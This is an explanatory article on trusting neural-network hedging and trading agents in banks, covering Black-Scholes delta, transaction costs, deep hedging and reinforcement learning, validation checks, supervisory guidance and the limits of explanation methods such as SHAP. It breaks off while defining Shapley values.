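# Trusting black-box hedging and trading agents: what explanations show and what else must be checked

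## How a hedging agent works and why it is called a black box

A hedging agent is a trained computer program that decides, at each trading time, how much of an asset to hold to offset the risk of an option. Since the 1970s, dealers have made that decision with a short formula and a good deal of judgment. More recently, researchers, many of them at banks, have trained neural networks to make it. In the best-known method, Buehler, Gonon and colleagues at JP Morgan and ETH Zurich trained networks on simulated prices to minimize a stated measure of risk (*Deep Hedging*, 2018).

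Such an agent can account for things the formula leaves out, especially trading costs. But its output includes no reasons, and no one can tell from its thousands of parameters why it holds 0.45 of a share rather than 0.50. One response is to explain the trained agent with a separate method. Another is to test it, monitor it and limit what it may do. People who build, use and supervise these agents disagree about how much trust each response can justify.

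### Options, delta and the Black-Scholes hedge

A call option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike) on a fixed date (the maturity). If the strike is 100 and the share ends at 110, the option is worth 10. If the share ends at 95, the option is worth nothing and the owner lets it lapse. The payoff is max(S − K, 0), where S is the share price at maturity and K is the strike.

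Before maturity, the option has a price that moves with the share price. Delta is the change in the option's price per unit change in the share price, and for a call it lies between 0 and 1. A dealer who owns a call with a delta of 0.50 and does not want to bet on the share can sell half a share short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later. If the share price then falls slightly, the call loses about half as much, and the short position offsets that loss. A dealer who has sold the call does the reverse and buys half a share. The dealer's income comes from the gap between the prices at which it buys and sells options.

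In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes showed that, under certain assumptions, a dealer who keeps adjusting a holding of shares and cash can reproduce the option's payoff exactly. The assumptions, as Zernikov (2026) lists them in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, are constant volatility, continuous trading and markets without frictions. Volatility here means the typical size of the share's fluctuations, stated per year. The Black-Scholes hedge holds the delta that the formula gives:

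delta = N(d), with d = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)τ] / (σ√τ)

N is the cumulative normal distribution, r the interest rate, σ the volatility and τ the time left in years. For a share at 100, a strike of 100, thirty days to run, volatility of 20% and no interest, the formula prices the call at about 2.29 and puts its delta at 0.51. Delta rises to 0.81 if the share jumps to 105 and falls to 0.19 if it drops to 95, so the dealer has to keep changing the hedge.

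Four of the five inputs are known. Traders can't observe the fifth, volatility, so they use implied volatility, the value that makes the formula match the option's market price. They recompute delta each day from that day's implied volatility, even though the formula assumes volatility is constant. This works fairly well, but implied volatility often rises when a share index falls. Higher volatility makes a call worth more, so the call then falls by less than its delta predicts. As Zernikov recounts, Hull and White showed in 2017 that the Black-Scholes delta therefore need not minimize the variance of hedging errors.

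### One day's hedging error

The hedging error is the profit or loss left after the option and its hedge are added together. For a dealer who owns one call and has sold δ shares short, the error over one day is the change in the call price, minus δ times the change in the share price, minus the trading cost:

error = (Cₜ₊₁ − Cₜ) − δₜ(Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ) − c Sₜ |δₜ − δₜ₋₁|

C is the call price, S the share price, and c the cost as a fraction of the value traded. In an example that leaves out the cost for now, the Black-Scholes delta is 0.50. A second dealer prefers a smaller hedge of 0.45.

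On the first day the share rises by 1.00 and the call by 0.45. The dealer with δ = 0.50 makes 0.45 on the call and loses 0.50 on the short position, a net loss of 0.05. The dealer with δ = 0.45 breaks even. On another day the share falls by 1.00 and the call by 0.55. Both dealers lose 0.55 on the call. The dealer with δ = 0.50 makes 0.50 on the short position, again a net loss of 0.05, while the dealer with δ = 0.45 makes 0.45, a net loss of 0.10.

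The first day follows the usual pattern for an index, in which implied volatility drops as prices rise and limits the call's gain. The second day departs from that pattern, for instance because implied volatility fell along with the share price. If the pattern had held, the call would have lost only 0.45, the full hedge would have gained 0.05 and the smaller hedge would have broken even. The smaller hedge is therefore a sensible correction as long as share prices and implied volatility move in opposite directions, but it doubles the loss on a day like the second.

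### Trading costs and the no-transaction band

Every trade costs money, through commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices. At a cost of 0.1% of the value traded, moving the hedge from 0.51 to 0.81 of a share priced at 105 costs about 0.03. That is more than half of the 0.05 error above, and a dealer may pay such costs many times before maturity.

Kallsen and Muhle-Karbe (2012) point out in *Option Pricing and Hedging with Small Transaction Costs* that even the narrow spreads of the most liquid markets invalidate the replication argument, because following delta continuously requires endless trading. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1995 theorem showing that, with proportional transaction costs in a Black-Scholes market, the cheapest way to be certain of covering a call is to buy the whole share, which costs far more than any customer would pay for the option.

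The hedger therefore has to accept some risk and decide when a trade is worth its cost. If the share moves a little today, it may move back tomorrow, and the money spent on rebalancing is gone. Imaki, Imajo and colleagues (2021) give this intuition in *No-Transaction Band Network* for leaving the position alone while it stays within a range around delta, the no-transaction band. Once the position falls outside the band, the hedger trades only to the nearest edge. Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner (2016), in *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs*, state the condition in terms of value. Not trading is best whenever an extra unit of money in the risky asset is worth less than it costs to buy and more than a sale would bring in.

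For small costs there is a formula for the width, which Whalley and Wilmott derived in 1997. The band extends on each side of delta by

(3 c S Γ² / 2λ)^(1/3)

where λ measures the hedger's aversion to risk and Γ (gamma) is the rate at which delta itself changes with the share price. In the example with the share at 100, gamma is about 0.07. With a cost of 0.1% and λ = 1, the half-width comes to 0.09, so any holding between 0.42 and 0.60 is good enough. If the share then jumps to 105, the band moves to roughly 0.74 to 0.88. A hedger who held 0.51 trades up to 0.74 and stops there, short of the 0.81 that the Black-Scholes hedge calls for.

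The band's width varies with the cube root of trading costs, so cutting costs to a tenth narrows the band by only a little more than half. Kallsen and Muhle-Karbe generalise the result to a wide class of price models. The band should be wider when the target moves about a lot, to save on trades, and narrower when the share price does, because straying from the target then does more harm. For the kind of investor they study, two thirds of the harm done by small costs comes from paying them and one third from being off target.

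Because of the band, a hedging rule must use yesterday's position to find today's best one, which is unnecessary without trading costs. Costs also make exact solutions unavailable, even in the simplest models. Dealers have instead adjusted their hedges by hand. *Deep hedging and the end of the Black-Scholes era*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes how a JP Morgan team tried in 2008 to automate the hedging of a derivatives portfolio from delta and similar sensitivities. The team soon gave up because the strategy needed constant manual adjustment for trading costs and other frictions.

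### Deep hedging, step by step

Deep hedging searches for the hedging rule directly, without the formula. Buehler and colleagues take the position of a dealer who has sold the option. The dealer owes the payoff and buys shares to cover it, so the signs are the opposite of those in the cases above. Their main experiment runs over thirty trading days.

1. On each day the network receives market information and the position carried over from the day before. The information can include prices, implied volatilities, trading signals or news. In the experiment it is the logarithm of the share price and the current variance of the share.
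2. A small network turns these inputs into new holdings. There is a separate network for each day, with two hidden layers of 17 units. The dealer can trade the share and a variance swap, a contract whose value depends on volatility.
3. A simulator generates price paths. The authors use the Heston model, in which volatility itself fluctuates at random, but the training algorithm sees only the sampled paths and none of the model's equations.
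4. For each path the program computes the total profit or loss at maturity: −Z + p + Σ δₖ(Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ) − C. Here Z is the payoff owed to the customer, p the price the customer paid, the sum is the gain or loss on the holdings, and C is the total of all trading costs.
5. A risk measure reduces the outcomes on all paths to one number. With expected shortfall at 99%, for example, that number is the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes.
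6. The program calculates how the number would change if each weight in each network changed slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the risk. It then repeats the procedure with another batch of 256 paths.

Every operation from the first input to the final number is differentiable almost everywhere, so the correction in step 6 passes back through all thirty days. It therefore accounts for how much a trade on day 3 contributed to a loss on day 30.

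In a market without trading costs, the trained networks can be compared with a theoretical hedge. They came close to it, without having been given it, when the risk measure was the average over the worst half of outcomes. The option's ordinary theoretical price was 1.69, but a dealer who hedged optimally would need to charge 1.94 if they judged risk by the worst half of outcomes and 3.49 if they judged it by the worst 1%. Networks trained on the worst 1% had smaller extreme losses but a larger average error than those trained on the worst half. Neither hedge is correct in any absolute sense, so someone who inspects a deep hedging agent without knowing its risk measure cannot tell its mistakes from the effects of that measure.

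A theorem shows that large enough networks can approximate the best strategy as closely as desired, but there is no guarantee that training will find it. Imaki and colleagues trained an ordinary network of this kind with trading costs for 1,000 rounds, each on 50,000 simulated paths, and it still had not converged. They attributed this to each position depending on the previous one. Their own network, which converged in fewer than 100 rounds, outputs the two edges of a no-transaction band. If the current position lies outside the band, a fixed rule moves it to the nearest edge.

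### Reinforcement learning and the second network

Buehler and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning, which is correct in a broad sense. Others keep the term for methods that learn from the consequences of single actions. The two kinds of method can go wrong in different ways. Fathi and Hientzsch (2023), in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents*, trained one agent of each kind on the same hedging problem at the bank Wells Fargo.

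In reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. In Fathi and Hientzsch's setup, the state consists of the time, the share price, the option price, the option's delta and the current holding, and the action is the new holding. The policy is the function the agent uses to turn states into actions. Deep hedging uses a similar function but trains it on the final result of a whole path. Here the policy learns from a second network, the critic, which estimates the value of each action. That value is the total reward expected from taking the action in a given state and following the policy from then on.

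The agent learns through DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains the critic and policy networks in alternation. The critic's estimate for today should equal today's reward plus its own, possibly discounted, estimate for tomorrow, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sides. The policy network then shifts towards actions with higher critic estimates. Random noise added to the actions makes the agent try positions it would otherwise never take, and the training examples come from a stored set of past transitions.

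The critic is the weak point, because if it overrates an action by accident, the error pushes the policy towards that action. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), which Zernikov uses, trains two critics and relies on the lower of their estimates. It also adds noise to the actions used in the critics' targets, so that a single overrated action counts for less, and updates the policy less often than the critics. These changes help, but a reinforcement-learning hedger still learns its positions from the estimates of a network that is not used after training.

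Researchers and practitioners still use these designs. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (2026) compares a TD3 agent with delta hedging on S&P 500 options. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PPO, an algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. The paper trains the agent on Heston paths and then applies it to market data from 2019 to 2022.

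A stepwise learner needs a score for every day. Fathi and Hientzsch use the stepwise mean-variance cost, which the agent tries to keep low:

cost = −profit + (λ/2) × profit²

The first term rewards gains and the second penalises large results of either sign. Lower scores are better. With λ = 20, a loss of 0.05 scores 0.075 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.20. A gain of 0.05 scores −0.025, but a gain of 0.20 scores 0.20, the same as a loss of 0.10. Large gains are penalised deliberately, because a position that makes a lot of money in one day was poorly hedged and might have lost as much.

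If an agent loses 0.05 on Monday and gains 0.05 on Tuesday, deep hedging counts only the total, which is zero. The stepwise cost is 0.05. Zernikov trains with a third score that penalises daily losses and ignores gains, so Monday's loss still counts. Both daily scores also require an option price every day, from the market or the bank's own valuation model, whereas deep hedging needs only the payoff at the end. Three agents trained on the same prices can therefore learn three different hedges without any of them having failed.

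### What "black box" means here

Fathi and Hientzsch write that quants and traders who meet these methods tend to object at once to their black-box nature. The agent is a black box because it lacks a small, familiar model whose parameters are set by training. The problem is not secrecy, since a bank that trains its own agent has every weight on file and can compute the agent's position in any state.

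The Black-Scholes hedge has such a model behind it. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2021), in *Black-box model risk in finance*, note that the formula is concise, easy to understand and simple enough for a handheld calculator. Its one unobserved input, volatility, has a meaning, so a trader who sees a strange delta knows to check the implied volatility first. The deep hedging networks described above have 427 weights and biases for each trading day, or 12,810 in all. Zernikov's TD3 policy takes four inputs and has about 67,000 weights and biases. None of these parameters stands for anything in the market. Changing one alters the hedge in many states at once, and nobody could predict which states or by how much.

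Some neural networks in finance raise this difficulty more than others. Cohen and colleagues distinguish networks that do the calculations of an existing pricing model faster from networks that replace the handmade model. Anyone who doubts an answer from the first kind can check it against the slow calculation. Hedging agents mostly belong to the second kind. They can be compared with theory in special cases, such as a market with no costs or very small ones, and Buehler and colleagues made both comparisons, with good results. But a bank has little reason to train an agent for a market in which the formula already works, and where an agent is most useful, there is usually no right answer to compare it with.

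Giving up transparency may also improve hedging less than one would hope. Cohen and colleagues report that Ruf and Wang tested a fixed rule, which hedges calls with 0.9 times the Black-Scholes delta and puts (options to sell) with 1.1 times. With daily rebalancing, the rule beat 14 of 16 other models, including all the neural networks trained directly on price data. The test covered single periods without trading costs, so it left out what deep hedging was built to handle. Still, for a call with a delta of 0.50, the rule gives 0.45, the smaller hedge in the worked cases, without using a network.

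Researchers can make an agent's behaviour understandable in two ways. Post-hoc explanation applies a separate method to the trained agent's outputs without changing the agent. SHAP, for instance, uses a rule from game theory to divide each output among the inputs. Interpretability by design means trading with a model whose structure a person can read, such as a short formula or a small decision tree. Most researchers began with post-hoc explanation because interpretability by design restricts what the agent can learn.

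The line between interpretable agents and post-hoc explanations is not sharp. Aaslund, Berge and colleagues (2026), in *X Hedging*, replace the networks of deep hedging with sums of many small decision trees. They concede that these sums are not, strictly, fully explainable, even though a person can follow each tree. The band network of Imaki and colleagues ends with a step that any trader would recognise, but an ordinary neural network still sets the edges of the band. Distillation, which fits a simple formula to imitate a trained agent, can be either. If the bank keeps trading with the network, the formula is a post-hoc explanation and may misdescribe what the network does. That risk disappears if the bank trades with the formula itself, but the bank must still check whether the rule suits the market. The rule "hold nine tenths of delta" is easy to read, yet it lost 0.10 on the second day.

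## What quants, traders and bank supervisors ask for

In 2023, Fathi and Hientzsch reported the black-box objection as one of the main concerns that traders and quants (the specialists who build a bank's mathematical models) raise about hedging agents. Both were well placed to hear it because they worked in the corporate model risk group at Wells Fargo. Model risk is the risk of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. They state that the opinions in the paper are their own, and they don't say how many people objected or how often. Their professional experience can show that people object and on what grounds, but not how common the objection is.

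The objection bundles together several complaints, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

### Four complaints in one

Suppose again that a dealer owns a call with a delta of 0.50 and the agent sells only 0.45 of a share against it. The trader on the desk wants to know why. A good reason is that implied volatility usually moves in the opposite direction to the index. But a dealer whose hedge is 0.05 of a share too small also tends to make money when the market goes up, so if the agent trained on years of rising prices, the smaller hedge may be a bet that they will keep rising, which is a bad reason.

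Hans Buehler, who led the deep hedging work at JP Morgan, warns in Risk.net's 2022 profile of him, *Quant of the year*, that an engine trained on biased data will learn to make directional bets. His colleagues proposed a way to remove the trend from what the engine learns. The position is 0.45 in both cases, so the trader cannot tell from the number alone which case it is.

Traders also want a model whose assumptions they can dispute. In the running example, with the share at 105 and volatility at 20%, the Black-Scholes delta is 0.81. A trader who expects a rougher market can enter 30% instead and see delta drop to 0.73. Anyone who disagrees can then challenge the volatility figure, which both people understand. The agent's network has no such number. Someone who thinks the agent's hedge is too large can retrain the agent or overrule it, but cannot point to the assumption responsible.

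A neural network can also fail without warning. Cohen and colleagues write that the risk of using an inadequate model is easier to detect when the model is handcrafted, meaning that people built it from a few stated assumptions. A trader who enters a new volatility into Black-Scholes every morning sees each day where the model is wrong. A network returns a position for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and gives no margin of error. Its losses can also be hard to explain. According to a 2019 Risk.net editorial, *The machines are coming for your pricing models*, it is hard to pinpoint how neural networks come up with answers "or why something went wrong".

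Finally, someone has to be accountable for each trade. KeAi's *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (2026), a publisher's summary of a study of such networks, links black-box models to a lack of accountability and validation. A bank remains responsible for what its programs do, but neither the trader who approved a hedge nor the developer can explain why the network chose it, though the developer can describe the training. JP Morgan was early to address this need. The 2019 editorial reports that the bank hired Manuela Veloso, the head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, to lead its AI research, and that part of her job was to explain its projects to supervisors.

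A post-hoc explanation method such as SHAP gives a reason for the 0.45, but it doesn't change the network, so there is still no volatility to dispute. It can reveal a problem only if someone runs it regularly and knows what a bad explanation looks like. It also doesn't make anyone responsible for the agent. For that, a bank has to name a person who may overrule the agent or switch it off, and keep a record of what that person does.

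### Why explanations are not enough

Fathi and Hientzsch begin their argument with the state of interpretability research. Researchers define interpretability inconsistently, want it for different reasons and disagree about which models have it. Here they cite the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, whose work Cohen and colleagues also use to split transparency into three properties:

- a person can step through the model's operations in a reasonable time;
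- each part of the model has an intuitive meaning on its own;
- theory guarantees something about the algorithm, for instance that its training will converge.

The sums of trees in *X Hedging* meet the second condition better than the first. A neural network meets neither, and there is no general guarantee that its training will converge. A bank that asks its developers for an "interpretable" agent therefore needs to specify which condition it means.

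Explanation methods can also contradict each other about the same model. For example, the hedging agents that Fathi and Hientzsch trained receive the share price, the option price and delta, which rise and fall together, so one method may attribute a position mostly to delta while another attributes it mostly to the share price. A trader who sees both results would not know which to believe.

They conclude that one explanation, or even several, is not enough to establish trust. They still think explanations can give valuable insight and prompt further investigation, particularly when several methods agree. That is reasonable as long as the methods are independent, because two methods that rest on the same simplification can agree and both be wrong.

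The conclusion is sound, but there is a better reason for it than the contradictions. Two methods may disagree because they answer different questions, such as what the agent would do if delta alone changed, and which inputs move together with its positions on ordinary days. Both answers can be right. Even if researchers settled on one definition and one method, a correct explanation would describe the policy without showing the bank whether it suits the market. The nine-tenths rule, for example, needs no explaining and still suits some days badly. Fathi and Hientzsch do not make this argument, but it is why their further checks are necessary.

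### The further checks

Fathi and Hientzsch describe the checks briefly and don't specify most of the details. A bank with a trained hedging agent would carry out the checks roughly as follows.

An agent is adequate if it is the right kind of model for the job, regardless of how well it trained. To judge this, the bank reviews the inputs, the instruments the agent may trade, the trading costs and the measure of risk. If trades cost money and the inputs leave out yesterday's position, more training will not fix the omission. Cohen and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that learns to hedge perfectly in an environment with badly modelled trading costs and then performs poorly. Fathi and Hientzsch assume that the agent's trades do not move prices, which is adequate for small positions in a busy market but not for large ones.

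An agent is properly trained if the search for good weights found them and would do so again. Training starts from random weights and draws random examples, so the bank should repeat it and compare the results, as Fathi and Hientzsch did with both of their agents. Suppose five training runs produce agents that hold 0.45, 0.46, 0.44, 0.45 and 0.61 in the same state. The fifth is a reason to distrust the procedure, even if all five have similar average scores. The bank also has to check what the agent learned from the training data, because it may have learned to make directional bets like those Buehler describes.

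Generalisation is how well an agent performs on data that played no part in its training. Testing on new price paths from the same simulator shows that the agent has not just memorised its examples, but those paths share every assumption of the training. A different simulator tests those assumptions, and later market prices test them more severely. Fathi and Hientzsch used 1,000 new paths from the same simulator, and they list the move from simulation to real markets as future work. In the 2022 profile, Buehler calls JP Morgan's own results for exotic options (those with unusual payoffs) very good, but cautions that out-of-sample performance is untested.

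An agent is robust if small changes in its inputs or settings produce only small changes in its positions and results. Stressed performance is how well it hedges in rare and severe conditions, such as when volatility doubles or trading costs triple. Average results can't show stressed performance. Cohen and colleagues note that rare events can matter a great deal but historical samples contain few of them, and that many learned models favour the common case. In a stress test, the bank deliberately exposes the agent to rare events.

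For the smaller hedge of 0.45, the obvious stress test is a run of days on which the share price and implied volatility fall together. If delta stayed the same, ten days like the earlier example would cost 1.00, compared with 0.50 for the full hedge. If an explanation shows that the agent relies on the usual link between prices and volatility, testers know to include scenarios in which that link fails.

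The bank must also identify the conditions in which the agent performs worse or becomes less confident. Testers can worsen one condition at a time until the agent performs badly. Fathi and Hientzsch also suggest adversarial methods, in which a program searches for rare scenarios with a high risk of failure. Confidence is harder to measure, because policies like theirs output a single position. The bank would have to build a measure, for instance by running several separately trained agents and treating a wide spread in their positions as a sign of low confidence. In the example of the five training runs, the 0.61 would count as such a sign.

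Testing continues as monitoring after the agent goes live, because markets change. Cohen and colleagues suggest running handcrafted strategies in parallel as controls and studying when their performance differs significantly from the agent's. For the smaller hedge, the control could be a Black-Scholes hedge kept on paper. Losing more than the control on one day means little, but a month of such days would suggest that share prices and volatility no longer move in opposite directions. Cohen and colleagues add that learned models need more extensive monitoring than handcrafted ones.

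Safeguards are limits and fallbacks that contain the damage when something goes wrong. The 2022 profile mentions that banks might use the Greeks (standard sensitivities, of which delta is one) to set boundaries for the trading engine. A rule that positions must stay within 0.10 of delta would allow 0.45 and block 0.30, and it works even if nobody understands the agent. But because the rule relies on delta, it shares delta's faults, and it would block a hedge of 0.38 even if that were the best hedge that day.

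Fathi and Hientzsch write that only such a wide variety of checks can establish trust, understanding and control. They make a good case that each check can catch something the others miss, but they do not show that an agent that passes all of them is safe. None of the checks has a set pass mark, so the bank has to decide how severe a stress test should be and how much disagreement between agents it will accept.

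### Was the older practice any clearer?

Supporters of hedging agents can reply that the practice they want to replace was not transparent either, because it relied on traders' ad hoc adjustments for pricing anomalies. According to *Quant of the year*, the algorithm in JP Morgan's abandoned 2008 attempt to automate hedging could not make these adjustments. One such anomaly is volatility skew, the tendency of options with different strikes to have different implied volatilities.

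In a Risk.net podcast, *Hans Buehler on deep hedging and the advantages of data-driven approaches*, Buehler says that every trader who uses the classical models has such overrides, and that they are usually not systematic "in the strict mathematical sense". Jason Sippel, JP Morgan's head of global equities at the time of the 2022 profile, describes traders who worked "with the IP effectively in their head". Although anyone could read the formula, part of the actual hedge depended on a trader's judgement that was not written down.

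This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the old trading desk was transparent, but Buehler and Sippel were promoting its replacement. A reviewer can also question a trader, and can ask about the trader's correction of 0.05 separately from the formula's 0.50, whereas a network's output can't be split this way. Even if the old practice was just as opaque, that would only lower the standard for hedging agents, without showing that any agent meets it.

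Cohen and colleagues give a more damaging example of a handcrafted model. Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks valued securities backed by bundles of loans using copulas, formulas for how likely many borrowers are to default together. The copulas were too weak to capture the risks, but too large and complex for their users to understand and criticise. Cohen and colleagues think machine learning does not cure such problems, but lets practitioners "shift between different sources of risk", some of which were not a primary concern before. They compare handcrafted and machine-learning models under four headings.

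| Risk | Handcrafted model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Easy to fit to data, but misses some market behaviour | Captures fine detail, but needs much data and may fit noise |
| Sensitivity | Outputs vary smoothly, and users know what bad inputs do | Outputs can change sharply, and the effect of bad inputs varies |
| Attack | Hard to corrupt through its data, and easy for users to monitor | Open to manipulated data and hard to monitor, though developers can build in defences |
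| Drift | Rests on economic reasoning, with few parameters to update | Rests on patterns that may change, with many parameters to update |

The table implies a tradeoff for the 0.45 hedge. The agent may pick up a real link between prices and volatility that Black-Scholes leaves out, but the bank has to find out for itself when that link no longer holds.

Training on simulated data adds another risk, which Cohen and colleagues describe as a hidden layer of model risk in the training environment. At JP Morgan, for example, Buehler's team had far too little real market data to train a deep hedging network, so they built a market generator that included another neural network, a variational autoencoder. If that generator never produces days on which volatility and prices fall together, the agent will never learn to hedge them, and a bank that examines only the agent would miss the cause.

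Buehler's published remarks on working with opaque models are more about skills than explanations. In the 2019 editorial, he says that people who used to spend their time adjusting for the deficiencies of classical models "now need to understand how the statistics work". This skill suits Fathi and Hientzsch's checks, since a person who understands the statistics can judge training, generalisation and stress tests. But it doesn't give the trader a reason for holding 0.45 on a particular morning.

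JP Morgan was cautious with deep networks in 2022, and the success of its automated system, Flow Trader, is weak evidence that traders had come to trust them. Flow Trader quoted and hedged 70% of the bank's trading in Euro Stoxx flow options (standard contracts traded with clients). It relied on statistical regression, a much simpler technique than a deep neural network. Traders only glanced at its instructions before execution, so they could stop an absurd one but would probably not question a hedge of 0.45 instead of 0.50. The bank was testing a deep network on cliquets, options whose terms reset on a series of fixed dates, but let it trade only with the bank's own flow desk, which then hedged in the market.

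### What supervisors expect

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that was the main US text on these questions for fifteen years. Fathi and Hientzsch cite it when they write that regulations require a model's developers and users to test its sensitivity and robustness and to consider the results when deciding whether to use it. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

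SR 26-2 keeps the older text's three parts of validation. In outcomes analysis, a bank compares the model's outputs with what happened, which for a hedge means studying the hedging errors. In ongoing monitoring, it checks whether the model still performs as expected as products, clients and markets change. Explanations can help with the third part, assessing conceptual soundness, which concerns the model's design, including its assumptions and choice of data. The agencies accept that a review of the underlying theory suits some models, and that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. For a hedging agent, a bank could present SHAP scores, compare the agent's positions with a no-transaction band, or do both.

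Explanations are therefore one optional tool for one part of validation, and they do not replace the other two parts. The agencies and Fathi and Hientzsch agree on this. But the agencies do not specify how good an interpretability measure has to be. A bank that runs SHAP once and files the chart could claim to have used such a measure, even if the chart misdescribes the agent.

The agencies expect more work on riskier models. Risk rises with a model's complexity, the size of the portfolio it affects and the importance of its purpose, and the agencies generally regard models that manage a bank's financial risks as riskier than others. A network that hedges a large options book is high-risk by all of these measures. The agencies also call for "effective challenge", criticism from experts with the skill to judge the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to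 get things changed. This does more for accountability than an explanation method can, but it doesn't give the trader a single number to dispute, as there was with Black-Scholes.

If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. They also concede that material risk can remain after rigorous validation.

The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with unusually many or complex models.

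It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. The footnote with this exclusion defines neither term, so it is unclear at first whether the guidance covers hedging agents. Reinforcement learning researchers call any such program an agent, and Fathi and Hientzsch write of "autonomous hedging agents". But in 2026 most people use "agentic AI" for systems built on language models that plan tasks and use software tools, whereas a hedging agent maps a handful of numbers to a position.

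The narrower reading is more plausible, because deep hedging was eight years old when the agencies wrote, and neural networks of this kind are older. A literal reading could also, oddly, exclude an agent trained by reinforcement learning but include a deep hedging network with the same inputs and outputs. It could exclude JP Morgan's market generator as generative AI but include the network trained on its output.

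Even if a bank reads the exclusion broadly, the tools it excludes still face some scrutiny, because the agencies leave them to the bank's own risk management and governance. The scope of the exclusion may also become clearer. In the OCC's bulletin on the same guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies announced that they plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI.

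The UK has no AI-specific equivalent. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out general principles for model risk in its 2023 supervisory statement SS1/23. Banks may consider a model's interpretability and explainability when they grade its complexity, so an opaque model can attract closer scrutiny without being forbidden. In late 2025 the PRA met banks and insurers, who broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Similar meetings with chief risk officers covered explainability, data quality and ongoing monitoring. In an April 2026 letter, the Bank of England said an advisory group of public and private bodies was still working on explainability and the spread of AI into trading,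 among other subjects.

A 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, goes further in accepting opacity. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues observe that many supervisors' model risk guidelines do not explicitly mention explainability, although the guidelines' provisions on documentation and validation would be hard to meet with complex AI models. They suggest that supervisors may have to accept less explainability in exchange for better performance, provided that banks assess the risks properly and add safeguards. This makes performance tests decisive for hedging agents, because without them a bank cannot know whether the agent performs better.

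### What firms report

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK finance, ran their fourth survey of AI in the industry in summer 2026 and published the results in October as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that use of AI in autonomous trading and execution remained limited.

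凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that about 100 regulated firms completed the full questionnaire. The answers were self-reported. Of the respondents, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year.

"Agent" is a loose term here too. It presumably covers programs that handle documents or write code as well as any that trade, so the 2% is not the share of firms that have approved a hedging agent. The human role is also unclear. The same article names JP Morgan among the firms that do not let AI decide trades on its own, but in most of the bank's Euro Stoxx flow trades in 2022, the human part was a look at the machine's instruction. Both statements can be true, so a firm's report that people make the decisions may reveal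 little about what those people do.

These figures also don't show why firms hold back. Firms may want reasons for each trade, or they may worry about legal liability, cyberattacks or malfunction. In a global survey that the law firm Burges Salmon summarises in *An eye on AI in financial services*, lack of explainability ranked among the top risks, along with privacy, bias and unreliability. Regulators, firms and vendors differed markedly on some of the key risks. Such answers are good evidence of what people in finance worry about and what they say they permit, but only experiments with traders and agents can establish whether explanations help traders make better decisions or agents hedge better.

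Firms are also less strict in practice than the black-box objection would suggest. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these outside systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety. A bank that buys its hedging agent may have less information about it than one that trains its own. As the US agencies note in SR 26-2, a vendor may not hand over the code, the data or the method. The trader who asks why the agent holds 0.45 would then depend on the supplier for the answer, and the bank might be unable to retrain the agent to check whether it holds 0.45 again.

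## What theory says an explanation can guarantee

Suppose the supplier responds to the trader with a SHAP chart, which gives each of the agent's inputs a number. The agent holds 0.45 today and 0.50 on average, so the numbers add up to −0.05, with perhaps −0.04 for implied volatility, −0.02 for delta and +0.01 for the time left. A famous theorem supports this way of dividing −0.05 among the inputs, but it does not settle what a trader may conclude about the agent from the result. Most of what researchers have since proved on that question is discouraging.

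### Shapley values, SHAP and LIME

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff among the players who jointly produce it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses the example of a parliament with 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a majority. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the party that joins second always completes the majority. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, despite the difference in seats.

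In general, a player's Shapley value is what the player adds on joining, averaged over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of players, v(S) is the payoff that a group S can obtain alone, and the sum runs over every group S without player i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. Shapley proved that no other rule has all of the following properties:

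- efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of the full group minus that of the empty group;
- symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same value;
- dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group receives zero;
- additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in the two.

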